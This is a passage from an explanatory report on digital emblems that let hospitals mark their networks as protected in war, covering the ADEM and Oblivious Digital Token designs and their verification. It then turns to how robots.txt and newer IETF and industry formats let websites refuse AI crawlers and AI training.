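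The standard for a particular emblem may still depend on internet access, so this rule does not guarantee that an attacker could check a hospital's emblem offline. ADEM might allow offline checks in some cases. A device could send its emblem directly to an intruder on the hospital's internal network, and the draft accepts a type of address that works only within such a network. The intruder would need to have already stored the public keys of trusted authorities.

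### Why an emblem can attract attacks, and who decides

An emblem also helps attackers find hospitals. Rodenhäuser and colleagues worry that attackers could use emblems to compile lists of easy targets, or write malware that harms every marked system it finds. Someone who wants to exploit a painted cross usually has to get near the building, but a criminal on another continent could read thousands of digital emblems. In wars where armed forces bomb hospitals, emblems on medical devices could help them find hospitals and their staff. Syrian doctors had the same fear about lists of coordinates.

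Some attackers do not need this help. The Johns Hopkins researchers cite a criminal gang that targeted American hospitals using only information that was already available. Other criminals say they avoid hospitals. In March 2020 the news site BleepingComputer asked ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment, whether they would stop attacking health organisations during the pandemic. Several replied that they had never attacked certain facilities, including hospitals, and would not start. If those groups were sincere, an emblem could help them keep their word.

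Most of the experts consulted for the 2022 report thought the emblem's benefits outweighed its risks, though some disagreed. Both depend largely on where a hospital puts the emblem. Some attackers flood a server with traffic until it stops responding. They can do this without breaking into the network, so the emblem would have to be visible from outside for them to see it. But that visibility also makes the hospital easier to find. An emblem inside the network is safer, but only people who have already broken in can see it. DIEM's first emblems seem likely to be visible from outside, because DNS records are public.

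Publications from the project differ on who should weigh these risks. Fainchtein and colleagues leave the decision to each issuer. D'Cunha and Vignati say the "competent authority" should decide when, where and how to display the emblem. For a military hospital, that would normally be its own armed forces or defence ministry. The 2022 report leaves the choice to the protected organisation, but requires that a warring party's authority be able to direct the emblem's use.

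Under ADEM, the ministry decides whether to endorse the hospital and for how long, and the hospital decides whether to publish an emblem. Either can therefore stop the hospital from having an endorsed emblem, though the hospital can act faster because it only has to take the emblem down. This division seems sensible. The ministry may know more about the enemy, but the hospital knows which of its systems are vulnerable and will suffer the consequences if the emblem attracts an attack.

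### Servers shared with other users

A painted cross marks one building, but a server may hold a hospital's records alongside an army's supply database. An emblem on the whole server would falsely mark the army's data as protected. Rodenhäuser and colleagues say that hospitals must not mark an entire server or cloud unless everything on it has a medical or humanitarian purpose. Linker's draft has the same rule for domain names.

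The draft makes it difficult to share an address, even when the other websites there are harmless. Many small organisations rent space from a hosting company that puts hundreds of websites at one address. If a clinic marked its domain name, the emblem would cover everything running at that address, including another customer's online shop. The draft mentions *ports*, the numbers that distinguish services at one address, but its format has no field for them, so the clinic cannot mark only its own service. It has to get a separate address or leave its website unmarked.

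The clinic could get its own address by renting a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares its hardware with others. The draft allows an organisation to mark a virtual machine. But an attacker who disabled the physical machine to get at a military customer would also shut down the clinic's virtual machine, perhaps without having looked up its address.

Marking data in shared storage is harder still. Rodenhäuser and colleagues wanted an emblem that could mark only a hospital's files in a cloud, so that malware could skip them. ADEM's identifiers cover addresses and domain names but not individual files. Microsoft, a large cloud provider, has promised to explore how its technology could help medical organisations mark their systems, but has not yet described how.

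Even a hospital that runs its own network may have trouble marking its medical devices, because manufacturers and safety rules often prevent staff from changing the software. The 2022 report therefore suggests marking the network the devices connect to, but the hospital would then have to keep everything unprotected off that network. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025), which proposes a rival emblem, warns that someone could deliberately send the traffic of unprotected devices through a marked device. In its design, each device would generate fresh proof of its protection instead of displaying a fixed emblem.

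A hospital on an unmarked shared server is still protected, but an attacker would have to find out some other way that it is there. The clinics most likely to rent shared space also have the least money to move. Stéphane Duguin of Protect.ngo told Swissinfo that nobody yet knows what the emblem will cost, and that some organisations may lack the money or skills to adopt it.

### Progress since 2024

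On 31 October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes all the states party to the Geneva Conventions, adopted by consensus a resolution on digital threats. In it, the conference encouraged the ICRC to keep consulting states and Red Cross organisations about the emblem. This is useful political support, but it falls well short of an agreement to adopt the emblem. A few weeks later the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, pledged to promote the emblem's use.

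DIEM's charter dates from May 2025, and the group began work that July. Besides the requirements, the group is supposed to produce a general architecture, a way to bind emblems to what they mark and a way to find the emblems. In December 2025 the states party to the 1954 Hague Convention, which protects cultural property in war, also expressed support for a digital emblem. Museums and archives could use a digital version of the Blue Shield, the convention's sign.

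#### The NATO exercise

*The Digital Emblem* (Linker, 2026), a summary of a conference talk, reports that the prototype had its first test with NATO in a 2025 military exercise. Linker points out that most security systems are built for people their owners want to let in, whereas this one depends on people the owners want to keep out. An exercise with military hackers is therefore a sensible place to try it.

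Linker does not name the exercise, but it was probably Crossed Swords, run by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) in Tallinn. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025) lists the use of ADEM among the exercise's research projects. About 240 people from 40 countries took part, some practising attacks and others defence, and legal advisers were involved in the planning. The centre announced the start of the exercise on 4 November 2025.

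Neither Linker nor Dall and Hladky report what the test measured or how it went. Swissinfo reports that several national Red Cross societies have also tested the prototype, but gives no results. The public therefore doesn't know how many marked systems the attackers noticed, how long the checks took or whether the emblem led anyone to change a plan. Even good results would need some caution, because participants may look for an emblem more carefully in an exercise than they would in a war.

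#### The second phase

The ICRC launched the second phase at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, on 9 July 2026. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) lists Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, Microsoft, and the British and Australian Red Cross among the partners. Microsoft says the work will test how organisations can deploy the emblem in real conditions and how others can find and verify it.

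La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that one question still to be settled in the new phase is who could certify that an organisation is humanitarian. ADEM provides the format for an endorsement, but a defence ministry cannot use it to determine which charities deserve one.

The technical standards are also unfinished. DIEM's requirements reached version 03 on 6 July 2026. The ADEM draft of January is Linker's own submission, which the group has not adopted, and it was due to lapse on 19 July unless he replaced it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, is working in parallel. Its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* (2025) describes a planned report, not a standard, on how the ITU and the IETF could work together. The report is due in January 2028, and the ICRC,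 Saudi Arabia, Microsoft and the chip company Broadcom support the work.

The World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, presented the emblem as one of its outstanding projects on 2 November 2026, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026). Interest from China is valuable because all sides in a war would have to recognise the emblem, but the award does not commit the Chinese armed forces to anything.

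States would eventually have to write the emblem into IHL. They could amend Annex I, the rules on light and radio signals last revised in 1993, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. Two warring parties could also agree to use the emblem, as the annex allows, but they would have to negotiate and set it up while fighting.

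## Checking that a digital emblem is authentic

Military hackers who find an emblem on a server need to know whether a real hospital issued it and whether it belongs to that machine. They also need to check this without alerting the people they may be about to attack.

A soldier who sees a painted cross cannot check who put it there. Haberman (2024) notes that nothing ties a physical emblem to a particular place, time or object, and that nobody can revoke one that has been abused. Anyone can move a flag from a clinic to an arms store, and usually only a later investigation can establish that they did. A digital emblem can contain an address, an expiry date and a signature that fails verification if anyone alters either one.

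### Looking without being noticed

A soldier can look at a red cross through binoculars without the hospital knowing. Linker (2024), in *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem*, wants the same to be possible online and calls this *covert inspection*. Fainchtein and colleagues call it *undetectable validation*. They expect armed forces to choose a target first and only then check it for an emblem, so a check is a fairly good sign that an attack is coming. If the target's owner could detect the check, they could use the emblem as an intrusion alarm. A supply depot could publish a worthless emblem to learn who was looking. Armies would soon stop checking, and real hospitals would lose the emblem's protection.

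A server could avoid this problem by sending its emblem to everyone who connects. Ordinary visitors would ignore it, and an attacker would look just like them. Linker's 2024 problem statement required this approach, but newer designs rely on the domain name system (DNS), where someone has to request the emblem. A companion to the ADEM draft, also by Linker, stores an emblem and its endorsements in DNS text records. In *DNS Architecture Considerations for Digital Emblems*, Reid (2026) also expects people to publish and retrieve emblems through DNS.

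What a DNS query reveals depends on who sees it. Computers usually send their queries to a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users, so the hospital's own name server may see only the resolver, and an army could hide among the other users. But people reading a web page need only the server's address, so a request for an emblem could stand out even if nobody knew who had made it. ADEM's developers have built a prototype browser extension, and if enough ordinary people used software that looked up emblems, their requests would help to conceal an army's.

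Fainchtein and colleagues say every design must specify who can detect that an emblem is being checked, and under what conditions. They say some detection may be acceptable if the validator can't be singled out from a large enough group.

### ADEM's checks in order

Suppose a military hacker has obtained a hospital's emblem and its endorsements. Linker's core draft sets out how software should check them, starting from a public key that the army already trusts.

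1. *Signature.* The software checks the signatures on the hospital's own tokens. The hospital's endorsements must form an unbroken chain from its root key to the key that signed the emblem. None may have expired, and the emblem must stay within the limits that each one sets.
2. *Organisation.* The software checks that the root key belongs to the organisation named in the emblem, using the public certificate logs.
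3. *Endorsement.* The software checks what other organisations, such as a defence ministry, have signed about the hospital. It ignores endorsements that have expired or do not cover the emblem, and lists the organisations behind the rest.

An unsigned emblem goes through none of the three checks, and a signed emblem that names no issuer goes through only the first. The draft defines eight possible results, ordered from weakest to strongest.

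| Result | What the validator has learned |
|---|---|
| Unsigned | Someone published an emblem without signing it |
| Invalid | A required check failed |
| Signed, untrusted | The signatures are consistent, but the validator does not already trust any of the keys |
| Signed, trusted | The signatures are consistent, and the validator already trusts one of the keys |
| Organisational, untrusted | The logs link the root key to the hospital's website, but the validator did not already trust that key |
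| Organisational, trusted | The logs link the key to the website, and the validator already trusted it |
| Endorsed, untrusted | Another organisation vouches for the hospital, but the validator does not already trust its key |
| Endorsed, trusted | An organisation whose key the validator already trusts vouches for the hospital |

Software can return two results for one emblem. An army that has the hospital's key on file but not the ministry's would get both "organisational, trusted" and "endorsed, untrusted". Linker strongly advises against accepting an emblem that is only "signed, untrusted", because anyone can create a key. The validator should first confirm the key some other way, perhaps by contacting the hospital through a known intermediary.

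The draft is inconsistent about what happens when a ministry's endorsement expires and nobody else vouches for the hospital. In one step the software returns "invalid", but according to a note below it, the emblem should drop to the organisational grade instead. An invalid emblem marks nothing, so a late renewal at the ministry could weaken the hospital's emblem or cancel it, depending on which sentence a programmer followed. The draft also ranks unsigned emblems below invalid ones, although it treats an unsigned emblem as marking the server.

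Someone who can alter messages on their way to the validator can also cause an "invalid" result, because changing a single bit spoils a genuine signature. An army should therefore treat a failed check as a reason to investigate further, since the hospital's legal protection doesn't depend on its emblem.

#### Which keys to trust

The top grade may be hardest to reach when it matters most, when an attacking army checks an enemy hospital's emblem. Linker's 2024 problem statement assumes that most military validators can get authentic keys from their own government or an ally. But the enemy's defence ministry will probably have endorsed the hospital, so the army would grade the emblem "endorsed, untrusted" unless it had also loaded that ministry's key.

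Loading that key could mean only that the army is sure whose key it is, not that it believes everything the ministry signs. Linker's core draft gives no definite rule for choosing keys and leaves each army to decide how much evidence it wants before sparing a server.

#### What the certificate logs add

For the second check, the software calculates a fingerprint of the hospital's root key and looks for a web certificate with that fingerprint in one of its names. An endorsement signed with a root key includes identifiers for the log that lists the certificate and for the certificate's entry in it, so the software doesn't have to search every log.

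The certificate must still be valid. Linker recommends checking this offline, using the lists of revoked certificates that browser makers distribute. Checking offline also helps keep the check secret, because an online query could reveal to the company that issued the certificate which hospital an army was interested in.

The logs tie a key to a domain but do not prove that the domain's owner is a hospital. Anyone who controls a domain can get a certificate for it, including someone who has just registered a name that sounds medical. To rule out an impostor, the validator needs a trusted endorsement or its own knowledge of the organisation.

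#### What the formal proof covers

Linker notes in the problem statement that the 2023 paper introducing ADEM contains formal security proofs. The proofs cover an active network adversary, someone who interferes with messages in transit, and they give a strong guarantee against outsiders forging or tampering with an emblem.

The proofs cover the 2023 design, and the format and procedure have changed since. Linker argues that any later proposal needs equally rigorous analysis, and the contradiction over expired endorsements supports this. ADEM also relies on the honesty of whoever runs the marked network, who in a war may be the enemy.

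### When the network's owner is dishonest

*Oblivious Digital Tokens*, which Mihael Liskij and three colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, drops that assumption and treats both sides as adversaries who will exploit the emblem in any way they can. Co-author David Basin also helped design ADEM.

ADEM marks names and addresses, but the owner of a network decides which machine uses which name or address. A dishonest owner can therefore rearrange the network so that an unprotected machine appears protected. Every signature would still verify, because the emblem is genuine.

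In the description of ADEM published by the ICRC (2021), hospitals claim protection for their infrastructure "as it appears to outsiders", meaning a type of communication at a network address. ADEM's designers did not promise that it would identify the physical machine. An attacker outside the network often can see only the address and the type of communication. But an attacker who has already broken in and wants to know whether a particular computer belongs to a hospital needs something tied more closely to the device.

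Liskij and colleagues set three requirements for such an emblem:

- *Binding integrity*: nobody can make an unprotected device appear protected.
- *Verification obliviousness*: nobody can detect a check, including the device's owner and the organisation that issued the emblem.
- *Security preservation*: a check reveals no private information about the device that would make it easier to attack.

These requirements conflict. The obvious way to identify a device with certainty is to query it in detail, but its owner might notice the queries, and the responses might help an attacker.

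#### How an Oblivious Digital Token works

In the proposed solution, the device creates a new emblem for each connection. This relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the device's operating system cannot read or alter. The organisation that issues the emblem, such as the ICRC, installs a small program there, with its own certified signing key.

The attacker must already have a program running on the device. A check then goes as follows:

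1. The attacker's program opens an ordinary encrypted connection to a server that the attacker controls.
2. The sealed program uses the connection's secret key to choose unpredictable places in the memory of the program that opened it. It reads them and condenses the contents into a short code called a *hash*.
3. The sealed program sends the server a signed token based on the hash.
4. The attacker, who knows what the memory of its own program should contain, checks whether the token matches.

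A match shows that the attacker's program and the sealed program are on the same device, which must be a protected one. To fake this for an unprotected device, its owner would have to copy the right pieces of memory to a protected device before the sealed program read them, without knowing which pieces it would choose. The owner also wouldn't know which program was the attacker's, so copying everything would mean copying every program. Liskij and colleagues consider this equivalent to running the programs on the protected device.

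A token containing the hash itself could leak information about the device's memory, so the attacker and the device compare hashes without revealing them. The device's hash is *d*, and the hash the attacker expects is *e*. They use a mathematical group with a public element *g*, in which it is easy to raise an element to a power but very hard to work out which power someone used.

The device sends a random element *u*. The attacker picks a secret number *s* and replies with v = gˢuᵉ. The device then picks its own secret number *t* and sends back two elements, y = gᵗ and z = vᵗu⁻ᵈᵗ. Substituting for *v* gives:

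z = gˢᵗu⁽ᵉ⁻ᵈ⁾ᵗ

If the hashes match, the second factor disappears and *z* equals yˢ, which the attacker can calculate. If they differ, that factor hides *d*, and the attacker learns only that one guess was wrong.

The exchange also hides the check from the device. A server normally sends a random number when it sets up an encrypted connection. The attacker's server instead sends an encoded form of *v*, which the device cannot distinguish from a random number, so the device creates a token for every outgoing connection.

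#### Proofs and costs

Liskij and colleagues proved binding integrity with Tamarin, a tool that analyses security protocols. In their model, the dishonest owner can control the network and the device's ordinary software. They assume that the sealed program is secure and that the owner can copy only a small part of a program's memory in time.

They proved the other two properties mathematically. In one scenario, the attacker knows everything in a program's one megabyte of memory except a 256-bit secret key, and makes a million attempts to learn part of that key. The chance of success is about 2⁻⁵⁹, or less than one in 500 quadrillion.

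They also built a prototype on a laptop. Over 1,000 connections, setup took an average of about 164 milliseconds with the token and 20 without it. Every connection was local to the laptop, so almost all of that time was computing. A device that handled its connections one at a time could set up about six a second instead of 50. That may hardly matter for a bedside monitor that rarely opens a new connection, but it could slow down a busy server. The attacker's server needed less than one extra millisecond.

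#### Limits

The method needs special hardware and does not work on cloud virtual machines, which many small clinics would have to use. The prototype relies on Intel's SGX technology, which Intel has deprecated for future desktop and laptop processors but still offers on server chips. Researchers have also extracted secret keys from trusted execution environments. An owner who did this could copy the emblem to any machine, although checks would still be undetectable.

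The prototype also disrupts connections to servers that use OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because it sends its token in a type of message that OpenSSL no longer supports. Liskij and colleagues suggest sending the token through ICMP instead. Hospitals would also have to install software on their devices, but manufacturers and safety rules often prevent this.

A more basic problem with the token is that an army has to break into a computer to learn that it belongs to a hospital. The break-in could disturb a fragile medical device and breach the duty to respect hospitals. A careful army would first check for an ADEM emblem from outside. Liskij and colleagues suggest that organisations use both systems, which seems most sensible. ADEM would warn attackers away before they broke in, and the token would give those already inside better evidence about a particular device.

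A successful check proves protection, but protection may still apply when a check fails. The device's owner may have interfered with the token, or the hospital may never have installed the software.

### Proving a violation later

After an attack, a hospital may want to show that its emblem was visible, and an investigator may want to know whether the attackers saw it. Fainchtein and colleagues define three levels of *proof of presence* for this.

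| Level | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone could have found and verified the emblem at the time of the alleged violation |
| 2 | The attacker also obtained it |
| 3 | The attacker also verified it |

Level 1 evidence rebuts an attacker's claim that there was no emblem. It could also support a claim that the attacker failed to take the feasible precaution of checking for one. It does not show that the attacker knew the server belonged to a hospital, which matters if a prosecutor wants to prove an intentional attack. Level 2 evidence brings the prosecutor closer to proving this. Level 3 evidence, which only the attacker can supply, would be stronger still.

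Fainchtein and colleagues treat Levels 2 and 3 as incompatible with undetectable validation. A hospital would have to detect an attacker fetching its emblem in order to record it, and armies that expected to be detected would not check for emblems.

Customs officers do not have this problem, because they don't need to hide from a diplomat that they are checking a diplomatic pouch. Fainchtein and colleagues suggest that an officer could sign a Level 3 record of the time, the place, the officer's identity and the result. The record wouldn't prove that nobody opened the pouch.

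Level 1 is probably the most that anyone can require for hospitals. A hospital cannot easily supply it alone, since it could sign an emblem after the attack and backdate it. A neutral organisation could regularly fetch the emblem and keep dated copies, but this would conflict with the requirement that hospitals can remove an emblem without trace. The organisation would have to keep its archive secret until someone alleged a violation, and protect it well, because it would amount to a list of hospital servers.

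An army could also log its own checks. Fainchtein and colleagues accept that a validator may hold Level 2 evidence about itself without breaking the secrecy requirement, as long as neither the hospital nor the authorities that endorsed it can see that evidence. The log would help the army's own investigators find out whether an operator had ignored an emblem. It would be less useful to anyone else, since an army that had knowingly attacked a hospital would have a strong incentive to withhold it.

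Careful attackers may want to prove that they checked a server for an emblem before attacking it, but Liskij and colleagues have not found a way to turn a record of the check into proof of due diligence that the attacker could not forge. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure that an army is telling the truth when it says it checked and found no emblem.

### Genuine emblems on misused servers

None of these systems can show what people use a server for. Linker's 2024 problem statement gives the example of a government that marks the equipment it uses to censor the internet. A technology company might also mark its general hosting service, by accident or on purpose, because some of its customers are hospitals. The signature, certificate and endorsement could all be valid in both cases. An Oblivious Digital Token would not help either, because it shows that an organisation registered a device as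 protected, not what its staff have done with it since.

Linker suggests that validators also watch how a marked server behaves to judge whether its emblem is plausible. If a server marked as holding patient records exchanges messages with an artillery unit all day, an army has good reason to investigate. But unusual traffic is weak evidence on its own, since a military hospital may have ordinary reasons to contact a fighting unit.

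ADEM makes misuse easier to trace. Hinck and colleagues worry that nobody can photograph a false electronic emblem, but anyone who receives an ADEM emblem can save it. If the emblem is backed by a logged root key, the organisation cannot plausibly deny that the key is its own. An investigator would still need separate evidence of what the server was doing.

It is less clear who would act on that evidence. The ministry that endorsed the emblem may be on the side that benefits from the misuse. An enemy army could stop trusting the ministry's key, but this would also downgrade the emblems of every honest hospital the ministry had endorsed.

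Authentication has even less effect on attackers who don't care whether they hit a hospital. Some criminals might respect an emblem to avoid unwanted attention, as Linker hopes, but others will ignore even a verified one. Attackers can also falsely claim afterwards that they found no emblem, a possibility that Liskij and colleagues leave outside their model. A dated copy held by a neutral party would at least show that the emblem had been there to find.

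## Publishing a refusal to AI crawlers

A digital emblem needs keys, certificates and endorsements, but a website can refuse an AI crawler with two lines of plain text that nobody has to sign or approve. These lines cover only which pages the crawler may fetch, not what its operator may do with those pages afterwards. Several newer formats are meant to cover that later use.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

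RFC 9309 (Koster et al., 2022), the robots.txt standard, specifies how a crawler should read the file. The rules in the file are requests and do not control access.

The file must be at the top level of the site, with its name in lower case. It covers one host, so a newspaper with a blog at blog.example.com needs another file there. The file consists of *groups*. Each group starts with one or more User-agent lines, which contain the names of crawlers, followed by Allow and Disallow lines, which contain paths. A crawler uses them as follows:

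1. It looks for groups with its own name, ignoring capital letters, and merges them if it finds several.
2. If no group has its name, it uses the group marked "*". If there is no such group either, it may fetch everything.
3. It compares the page's path with each path in its group and obeys the longest one that matches. Allow wins a tie.
4. If no path matches, it may fetch the page.

Suppose an invented newspaper, the *Harbour Gazette*, publishes this file:

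```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/2026/
```

OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot to index pages for search. ClaudeBot, which collects training data for Anthropic, has no group of its own. The three crawlers may fetch the following pages.

| Page | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ClaudeBot |
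|---|---|---|---|
| /news/flood | No | Yes | Yes |
| /press/logo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| /archive/2019/election | No | No | Yes |
| /archive/2026/election | No | Yes | Yes |
| /subscribers/briefing | No | Yes | No |

GPTBot may fetch the logo because "/press/" is a longer match than "/". The editor might not expect OAI-SearchBot to be allowed to fetch the subscribers' briefing, but a crawler with its own group ignores the "*" group completely. ClaudeBot may fetch almost the whole site, although the editor probably wanted to refuse AI training in general.

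If a request for robots.txt returns an error code from 400 to 499, such as 404 for a missing file, the crawler may fetch everything on the site. If the server fails and returns a code from 500 to 599, the crawler must not fetch anything from the site. After a long failure, such as 30 days, it may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy.

This distinction can cause problems for a site with a firewall. Firewalls often block crawlers with code 403. If a crawler receives a 403 when it requests robots.txt, it may treat the site as having no rules and fetch any page the firewall lets through.

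Crawlers may save the file but normally should not use a saved copy for more than 24 hours, so a new refusal can take about a day to reach them.

### One fetch, several uses

Once a crawler has downloaded an article, its operator can put the same copy in a search index, add it to a training set or give it to a chatbot as the source for an answer. Robots.txt has no field for allowing some of these uses and refusing others. According to *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026), Google said in an October 2026 video that the standard is about crawling, not how anyone uses the content.

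AI companies partly work around this by giving their crawlers different names for different jobs. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) lists three names each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's are ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for pages that a user asks about. A site can refuse one and admit the others.

The site then has to trust each company's description of its own crawlers. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, point out that a site owner can neither enforce nor verify a promise not to train on pages collected for search. They add that a page fetched for a chatbot user might still end up in training data if the company trains on its conversation logs.

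Google also checks robots.txt for rules addressed to "Google-Extended", which is not a separate crawler. Googlebot fetches the pages, and Google uses these rules to decide how it may use them. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), a site can use this name to keep its pages out of Gemini's training data and out of the material that Gemini Apps and Vertex AI draw on for answers. Google-Extended does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI features in Google Search, so a newspaper that refuses it may still find its articles summarised there.

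A site also cannot write a rule naming a crawler it has never heard of. Some AI developers do not need to run a crawler, because they use the public collection that Common Crawl gathers with its crawler, CCBot. The *Gazette*'s rule for GPTBot does not cover copies that OpenAI might obtain from that collection.

### Formats that state a purpose

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences (AIPREF) to standardise a way of stating what AI systems may do with content. The group is writing a vocabulary of uses and a separate document on how to attach preferences to pages. Under its current drafts, the *Gazette* could let every crawler in but refuse training with one extra line:

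```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The server could also send the Content-Usage line in each page's headers. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) gives each use one of three values: allowed, disallowed or unknown. The *Gazette*'s line leaves search unknown, and the draft lets each developer decide how to treat an unknown value.

In September 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, published its Content Signals Policy without waiting for the IETF working group. The policy has separate robots.txt settings for search, AI training and "AI input", which means using a page to produce an answer. Cloudflare adds these settings, as Content-Signal lines, to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. It also proposed them to the IETF in *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025). Mehri and colleagues found Content-Signal lines on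 26 of 569 startup websites (4.6%) in October 2026, but did not test whether any AI system reads them.

The Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), from a World Wide Web Consortium community group, is older and aimed at the EU opt-out. A site sets a flag to 1 to reserve its rights and can link to its licensing terms. The flag covers all text and data mining, so by itself it cannot separate AI training from other uses such as academic text analysis.

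Other formats focus on licensing. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a publisher link from robots.txt to a file of licence terms, including payment. *AI.TXT*, an individual proposal at the IETF, describes a file that would contain preferences, licence terms, required attribution and rules for particular agents. The start-up Spawning AI has a different format, also called ai.txt, which applies when a developer downloads media for training.

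Site owners can also mark individual pages or pictures. The art website DeviantArt proposed the tags "noai" and "noimageai", which go in a page's code. Few popular sites had adopted them by October 2024, when Liu and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular domains and found "noai" on 17 sites and "noimageai" on 16. Photographers can put a refusal in a picture's metadata, but web platforms often remove the metadata.

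A publisher could use all of these formats at once, but a developer learns of a refusal only if its software can read the format. More formats mean more work for publishers and more ways for a developer to miss a refusal without deciding to ignore it.

### The IETF's unfinished vocabulary

A common vocabulary would solve much of this problem. In September 2025 the AIPREF group thought it had one and issued a last call, the final request for objections before a document moves towards publication. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains why the last call failed. Several participants objected that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so refusing "AI" is a bit like refusing the Python programming language. Search engines, for example, use AI at many stages, even when they show the reader only a list of links.

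That month the group also moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026. At its October meeting in Zürich, the discussion shifted from what goes into AI systems to what comes out, according to Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025). The editors proposed three replacement terms: foundation model production, AI output and search. "AI output" soon attracted criticism too. IETF's *Session Summary* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the editors had removed both that term and the special treatment of search from the drafts.

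A search term returned to the vocabulary after a meeting in Toronto in April. The vocabulary draft of 19 August 2026 had two terms, *train-ai* and *search*, and carried a warning in capitals that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS". The companion draft on attaching preferences had expired, but its editors published a new version the same day. The next vocabulary draft, of 14 September, added a third term, *ai-use*, and still had a disclaimer about consensus, according to *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (Hidaka, 2026), an article from a Japanese web marketing company.

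*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that by early November the group had made progress on defining training and had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. It was still arguing about the use of content to produce answers.

#### Search

Many publishers want to appear in search results without supplying training data. Participants at the group's March meeting worried that a site refusing AI training might disappear from search, and some saw an imbalance of power, according to the IETF's minutes. Search engines train models to rank pages, so a strict ban on training could make ordinary search impossible.

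Keller and Thomson's August draft deals with this by letting a search service train models on the pages if it uses those models only for search. Results must link to the original, and any excerpts must help the reader judge whether a result is relevant. Generated summaries do not count as search. In the September draft, a preference about search takes priority over the other two terms, so "search=y, train-ai=n" would still allow a search engine to train its ranking model.

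Participants at the April meeting also voted, 75% to 25%, to drop a requirement that excerpts be verbatim. This allows for translation and text-to-speech, but some warned that the group would need to define precisely which changes are small enough to count.

#### Training

A broad definition of training would cover spam filters and tools for detecting child abuse images, which few publishers want to hinder. In April the group considered limiting the term to models with generative abilities or a generative purpose. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record the objection that the narrower definition would allow a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer trains a model for a harmless purpose and later uses it to generate text. Participants preferred to start from a broader definition.

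The later drafts went back to generative models, but whether a refusal applied now depended on how a developer used the model, not why it was built. A developer could train a spam filter on the *Gazette*'s articles despite a refusal, even if the model could also write. If the developer later used the same model to write articles, the refusal would cover the training after all. This seems a sensible compromise, although a publisher has no obvious way to find out how a company uses a model it keeps private.

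#### Answers

Publishers at the April meeting pressed hardest for a term covering *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a chatbot looks up pages and bases its answer on them. They cited data showing that crawling for this purpose is replacing traffic from search, so small publishers get fewer visitors. They also complained of garbled answers attributed to them, such as "Frankenstein recipes" combined from several sources.

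One participant objected that controlling how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The September draft defines *ai-use* as giving content to a generative model when the user has not directly provided it. Hidaka notes that the draft does not resolve the case of a reader who pastes a link into a chatbot and asks about the page. Krishna Madhavan of Microsoft has drafted an alternative vocabulary based on how search and AI products display content, according to the IETF's list of the group's documents.

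#### Reasons to ignore a preference

Some participants wanted the standard to list legitimate reasons for ignoring a refusal, such as research and accessibility, because libraries and universities tend to avoid legal risk and might otherwise give up lawful work. Others said the group had no mandate to write exceptions. The August draft has no such list. It lets whoever receives the preference decide whether to follow it, and states that existing copyright exceptions still apply. In *AI Preferences Signaling*, Badii, Bailey and Levy (2025) ask the group to consider how refusals affect people other than publishers, including their access to information.

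### The shared opt-out of October 2026

Four large AI companies have now moved ahead of the group on training. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a single robots.txt refusal. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, puts a purpose in the line where the name of a crawler would normally go. The *Gazette* could write:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
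Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

This refuses training on everything except the press pages and expresses a preference in favour of training on those. RFC 9309 allows letters, underscores and hyphens in a crawler's name, so existing software can already read the line. A crawler that does not recognise the name skips the group as if it were meant for another crawler. Cooper considers this the main advantage over Content-Usage. The approach would also spare site owners from updating a long list of crawlers.

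By the end of October, none of the companies had said that it already obeyed the new line. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to start in early 2027, according to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026). Anthropic has started building support but has given no date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" and says that its existing crawler controls will stay. The *Gazette* should therefore keep its rule for GPTBot and add one for ClaudeBot.

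The effect of the same three lines differs slightly between companies. At Google, they will also keep pages out of Gemini answers that cite the web. Sites that rely on Microsoft's older NoArchive or NoCache tags to refuse AI use will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch. Neither company will lower a site's search ranking for using the new refusal, which partly addresses the worry about disappearing from search.

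Kelley works for Anthropic, and his draft is an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF. The IETF receives more than 1,000 such submissions a year. Cooper expects that this may not matter, because adoption by the largest companies could make the draft the usual way to refuse training whatever the group decides. She is more critical of the proposal's omissions. Google and Microsoft, which represent almost the entire web search market, could have used the group's draft definition to let sites declare "search: yes; AI training: no", but the proposal does not include this option. It also has no term for answers, the use that most worried publishers in April.

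### Refusals tied to a page or to a work

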